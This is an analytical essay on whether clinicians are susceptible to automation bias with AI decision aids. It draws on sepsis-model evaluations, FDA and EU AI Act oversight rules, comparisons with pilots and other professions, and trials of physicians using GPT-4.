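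A benefit from one deployed system doesn't guarantee a benefit from another. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed about two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. The evaluation did not measure whether clinicians relied on the model. But clinicians who were reassured by the absence of an alert would have been wrong far more often than users of a good screening system, and a clinician who saw only a few patients at a time would have had little chance of noticing how poor the model was.

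## Whether clinicians can be assumed exempt

Few people say outright that clinicians are immune to automation bias, but the assumption is usually implicit in rules that require less of software because a clinician reviews its output. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the economics centre ZEW, says in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." He was speaking of AI in all fields, but American medical law contains an unusually explicit version of the idea.

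### Clinician review in American rules

In 2016 the US Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so its makers do not have to meet the Food and Drug Administration's requirements for devices. To qualify, the software must use ordinary medical information rather than images or continuous signals, and must give clinicians recommendations rather than directives. Its maker must also intend it to let clinicians "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

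FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains how makers can meet that last condition. They should state whom the software is for, what data it needs, how they developed and tested the algorithm, and what information is missing for the particular patient. The guidance is final but not binding. In three of its examples of software that the agency does not intend to regulate as a device, a clinician is supposed to review, revise and finalise the output.

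The condition requires software makers to enable a review, but not to show that doctors carry one out or that they catch wrong recommendations when they do. The FDA adds only that developers may sometimes need to test usability.

The FDA defines automation bias, describes omission and commission errors, and cites a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings. Its main response is to keep classifying software for urgent decisions, such as sepsis or stroke alarms, as a device, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA still has not said which decisions count as time-critical.

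Excluding urgent decisions solves only part of the problem. Under the definition that Jovchevski and colleagues propose, people who have no time to check are not showing automation bias. The bias occurs when they could have checked, and the FDA leaves those decisions to the clinician's judgement. The pilots who received the false fire warning had time to check it, and the physicians in Pakistan had about twelve and a half minutes for each case, but wrong advice still misled both groups.

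The experiments with mammograms and brain scans do not test this exemption directly, because software that analyses medical images is always a device under American law. Software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory results can qualify for the exemption, so the trials of physicians consulting a language model are closer to the situation Congress had to consider.

Regulators can also judge software on its own measured performance, without assuming that a specialist will catch its errors. Sánchez describes a trial of an autonomous system that looks for diabetic eye disease, in which no specialist read the images at the point of care. In 900 people with diabetes, the system detected 87.2 per cent of cases of the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it. Both results met the targets set with the FDA.

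### Oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

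Awareness is a modest safeguard, since Skitka's briefing on the bias reduced only commission errors and did not eliminate them. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately verify such an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 contains no similar requirement for a medical diagnosis.

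*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can explain a system's weaknesses to a hospital, for example, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The law that amended the Act's timetable took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The law firm Freshfields lists medical devices among those products.

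Article 14 of the AI Act may never apply to most medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for them. Under the proposal, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the Act's high-risk requirements would apply only if the Commission specifically extended them to medical devices.

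On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to back removing duplicate requirements. The committee also wanted health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The full Parliament was due to vote in mid-December, before negotiations with the member states. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, though its members have a commercial interest in independent testing.

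### The argument from other professions

The case against assuming that clinicians are exempt runs as follows:

1. Pilots, air traffic controllers, ship's officers and others whose work includes checking an automated aid sometimes accept its errors when contrary information is available.
2. Their training, experience and duty to check have not prevented this.
3. Clinical work often involves similar conditions: the aid is usually right, checking takes effort, other tasks compete for attention, and the clinician has to look for contrary evidence.
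4. An organisation that relies on clinicians to catch an aid's errors therefore needs evidence that they do so, and cannot infer it from their training and responsibility.

The best support for the first premise comes from experiments that also tested professionals without the aid, such as the one in which controllers missed a conflict more often when they had a conflict detector. Accident reports show that such failures also happen in real work. Neither source gives a rate for ordinary practice, but the conclusion does not need one, because it is about who has to provide the evidence.

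The argument from other professions to clinicians is an analogy, and it would fail if clinical work had some feature that the other professions lack and that prevents the bias. Experiments on clinicians show the bias directly, which makes the analogy less necessary. The other professions still offer evidence that medicine mostly lacks, including detailed investigations of what people did after years of using an aid that had seldom failed.

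### How clinical work differs

A doctor usually judges one patient or image at a time, whereas a pilot or ship's officer may watch a steady display for hours, so doctors should make fewer omission errors caused by wandering attention. But many of the errors in other fields also involved single decisions, such as which engine to shut down or where ice had formed. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Lyell and Coiera found the bias in single tasks, including looking for cancer on scans and interpreting electrocardiograms.

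Some clinical work also resembles monitoring. Intensive-care staff watch patients' vital signs, and screening radiologists read long series of mostly normal images. Radiologists in a screening programme like the one in the MASAI trial judge each mammogram separately, but about 199 of every 200 mammograms lead to no cancer diagnosis at screening.

A doctor may also reach a diagnosis before seeing the computer's. Having a diagnosis to compare with the advice ought to make a surprising recommendation easier to question. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis of a written case before giving their own. The others answered first with conventional resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

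Physicians scored 85 per cent overall when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82 per cent when they gave their own first. The confidence interval for this 3.0-point difference ran from 1.7 points in favour of the physician going first to 7.6 points in favour of the AI going first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

This does not show that forming a view first is useless against wrong advice. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the AI scored nearly 90 per cent on its own, so physicians would tend to do better the more it influenced them. The same influence from a poor AI would do harm. Pesapane's experiment is more relevant because it used deliberately altered advice. Reading the mammogram first gave breast radiologists little protection in that experiment.

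The order of work also affected the AI. When physicians answered first, the AI received their answers along with the case. Its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of a sample of 29 such cases, compared with 3 per cent of 29 cases where the AI went first. Some of the gap may exist because physicians who had already seen the AI's list deliberately suggested other diagnoses. But Everett and colleagues suspect that the physician's answers also influenced the AI's list. A doctor could then mistake the AI's agreement for an independent second opinion.

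Even in the trial, six of the 43 physicians told to answer first did not always follow the procedure. Their departures included giving the AI the case without their own answers. A hospital that relies on this safeguard would need to record the physician's answer before showing the AI's advice.

Clinicians often know things about a patient that the software does not. The FDA expects them to combine the software's recommendations with "other information and factors" they know about. This knowledge should help them reject advice that conflicts with it, such as a suggestion to use a drug the patient has already tried without success. Because the experiments used images and written cases, they may overstate how often doctors accept wrong advice about patients they have examined. Doctors may also have an advantage over software in drawing out a patient's circumstances and wishes, but Sánchez treats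 this as a hypothesis because the studies in his review did not test it.

Knowing the patient helps less when the error concerns something the doctor cannot observe, such as a small tumour on a scan. Many radiologists never meet the patient at all. Familiarity can also give people a reason to dismiss a warning sign, as it did with the hot pipe at Three Mile Island. A doctor who knows a patient has had harmless chest pain for years could make a similar mistake.

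The threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to prevent automation bias in clinicians, because pilots risk their licences and their lives and still show it. Liability may still help somewhat by encouraging clinicians to check, if they expect to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for accuracy reduced errors among people who were not pilots.

Liability can also push clinicians towards the aid, as two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment acknowledged. A doctor who overrules a correct alert leaves a record of having ignored it, while one who follows a wrong alert can blame the software. Sánchez also notes that an identifiable clinician is responsible for an unaided decision, whereas developers, hospitals and users share responsibility when an algorithm is involved. The clinical experiments did not vary liability, so they cannot show which effect is larger.

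The last apparent difference is that doctors often override alerts, especially prescribing software's warnings about drug interactions and allergies. This shows that they do not automatically obey every computer, but researchers can learn little about automation bias from an override rate unless they also know which alerts were correct.

Suppose a program gives 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are correct, and a doctor overrides 900. The override rate is 90 per cent whether the doctor followed all 50 correct alerts and 50 wrong ones, or overrode every correct alert and followed 100 wrong ones. Overriding alerts also does not prevent omission errors, because there is no alert to override when the program misses a dangerous prescription.

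People can also distrust one function of a system while trusting another, as ship's officers did with electronic charts. Jovchevski and colleagues note that research on automation bias has mostly neglected people's tendency to reject good automated advice, which others have studied as algorithm aversion. A doctor who habitually dismisses drug warnings might be prone to algorithm aversion with one program and to automation bias with another.

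### Second checks and slow feedback

Airlines organise checks more systematically than most hospitals do, with a second pilot to monitor and regular simulator sessions. Doctors seldom take comparable tests with faulty AI. Medicine also has strong checks, such as a pharmacist's review of a prescription or a second radiologist's reading of a mammogram, but they vary by task and country.

AI can weaken those checks by replacing one of the people involved. In MASAI, radiologists' workload fell largely because many mammograms had one human reader instead of two. The trial's results were good, so this is not evidence of harm. But a hospital that makes the same change depends more on the remaining radiologist to catch what the AI misses.

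Clinicians also tend to learn about their errors later. A pilot whose aircraft stalls knows almost at once that something is wrong, even if the cause is unclear. A radiologist who overlooks a cancer may hear of it months or years later, or never. If a radiologist reads mammograms from 5,000 women a year, about nine of those women would have cancers that appear between screenings, at MASAI's rate for standard reading. Some of the tumours would not have been visible on the original image, and only some of the others would reveal anything about the AI. The radiologist would therefore have few chances to learn when the AI is unreliable.

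The slower pace of much of medicine should make verification easier, provided that clinicians have some reason to begin it. Many doctors can order another test, ask a colleague or see how the patient responds before committing to treatment, whereas a missile crew or a pilot near the ground has no time to do the equivalent.

### Experience in different professions

Studies that compare people with more and less experience do not agree on whether it protects them.

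| People compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Pilots and non-pilots | Pilots detected more failures of the automation |
| Airline pilots with more and less experience | More experienced pilots made more omission errors |
| Radiologists with more and less experience | More experienced radiologists followed fewer wrong suggestions, but still many |
| Physicians with more and fewer years in practice, using GPT-4 | Years of experience made no significant difference to scores |

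Chance could explain some of the disagreement. If a study of 25 airline pilots found a correlation of 0.4 between experience and errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.69. The groups of very experienced radiologists were even smaller. The scores in the trial by Everett and colleagues combined the effects of good and bad advice, so the lack of a difference between senior and junior doctors does not show that they were equally easy to mislead.

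The studies also measured different errors. The airline pilots had to notice something the automation had not announced, whereas the radiologists had to judge a suggestion they were shown. Expert knowledge seems to help more with the radiologists' task.

Experience with a task is different from experience with an automated aid. The radiologists in the BI-RADS experiment had spent years reading mammograms, but the supposed AI was new to all of them. Senior airline pilots had years of experience of both flying and relying on automation that nearly always worked. Experience with the task should help people recognise a wrong answer, while experience with a reliable aid may lead them to think checking is unnecessary. If so, today's experienced radiologists may resist wrong advice better than future radiologists who have used a reliable AI for ten years. Nobody can test that until such radiologists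 exist, although researchers could already compare hospitals that adopted AI at different times.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite the results for both radiologists and airline pilots, and warn against drawing a general rule about experience from either. An employer has even less basis for assuming that a senior clinician's review is enough.

### Immunity, equal susceptibility and net harm

There is good evidence that clinicians are not immune to automation bias. In several experiments, radiologists, radiographers and physicians performed worse when an automated aid gave wrong advice or failed to prompt them, and some of these experiments also tested the same clinicians without the aid. Sánchez is more cautious, because much of the evidence for harm comes from single studies or imperfect designs and cannot show how large or lasting the effect is. This uncertainty matters more for estimating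 the rate of bias than for deciding whether clinicians are immune, because the claim of immunity would be false even if the bias affected only a minority of them.

It is not known whether clinicians are as susceptible to automation bias as pilots. Error rates from flight simulators and mammography experiments cannot settle the question, because the tasks differed in difficulty and some of the main studies had no unaided group. A fair comparison would need similarly reliable aids, unaided groups in both professions, and evidence contradicting the aid that both professions could recognise with similar effort. Even then, the answer would probably differ between reading a scan and interviewing a patient, as it does between watching a gauge and choosing a route.

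Whether an aid harms patients overall also depends on how often it is right and how well clinicians do without it. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors affect about 5 per cent of American adults in outpatient care, or 12 million people a year. An aid could mislead doctors in some cases and still reduce that total.

In a trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis could then revise their answers. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Their overall scores rose from 75 to 82 per cent, whereas an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same written cases, had found no clear benefit from ordinary GPT-4. Some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look at the case. Even when average scores rise, some patients can receive worse advice than the doctor alone would have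 given.
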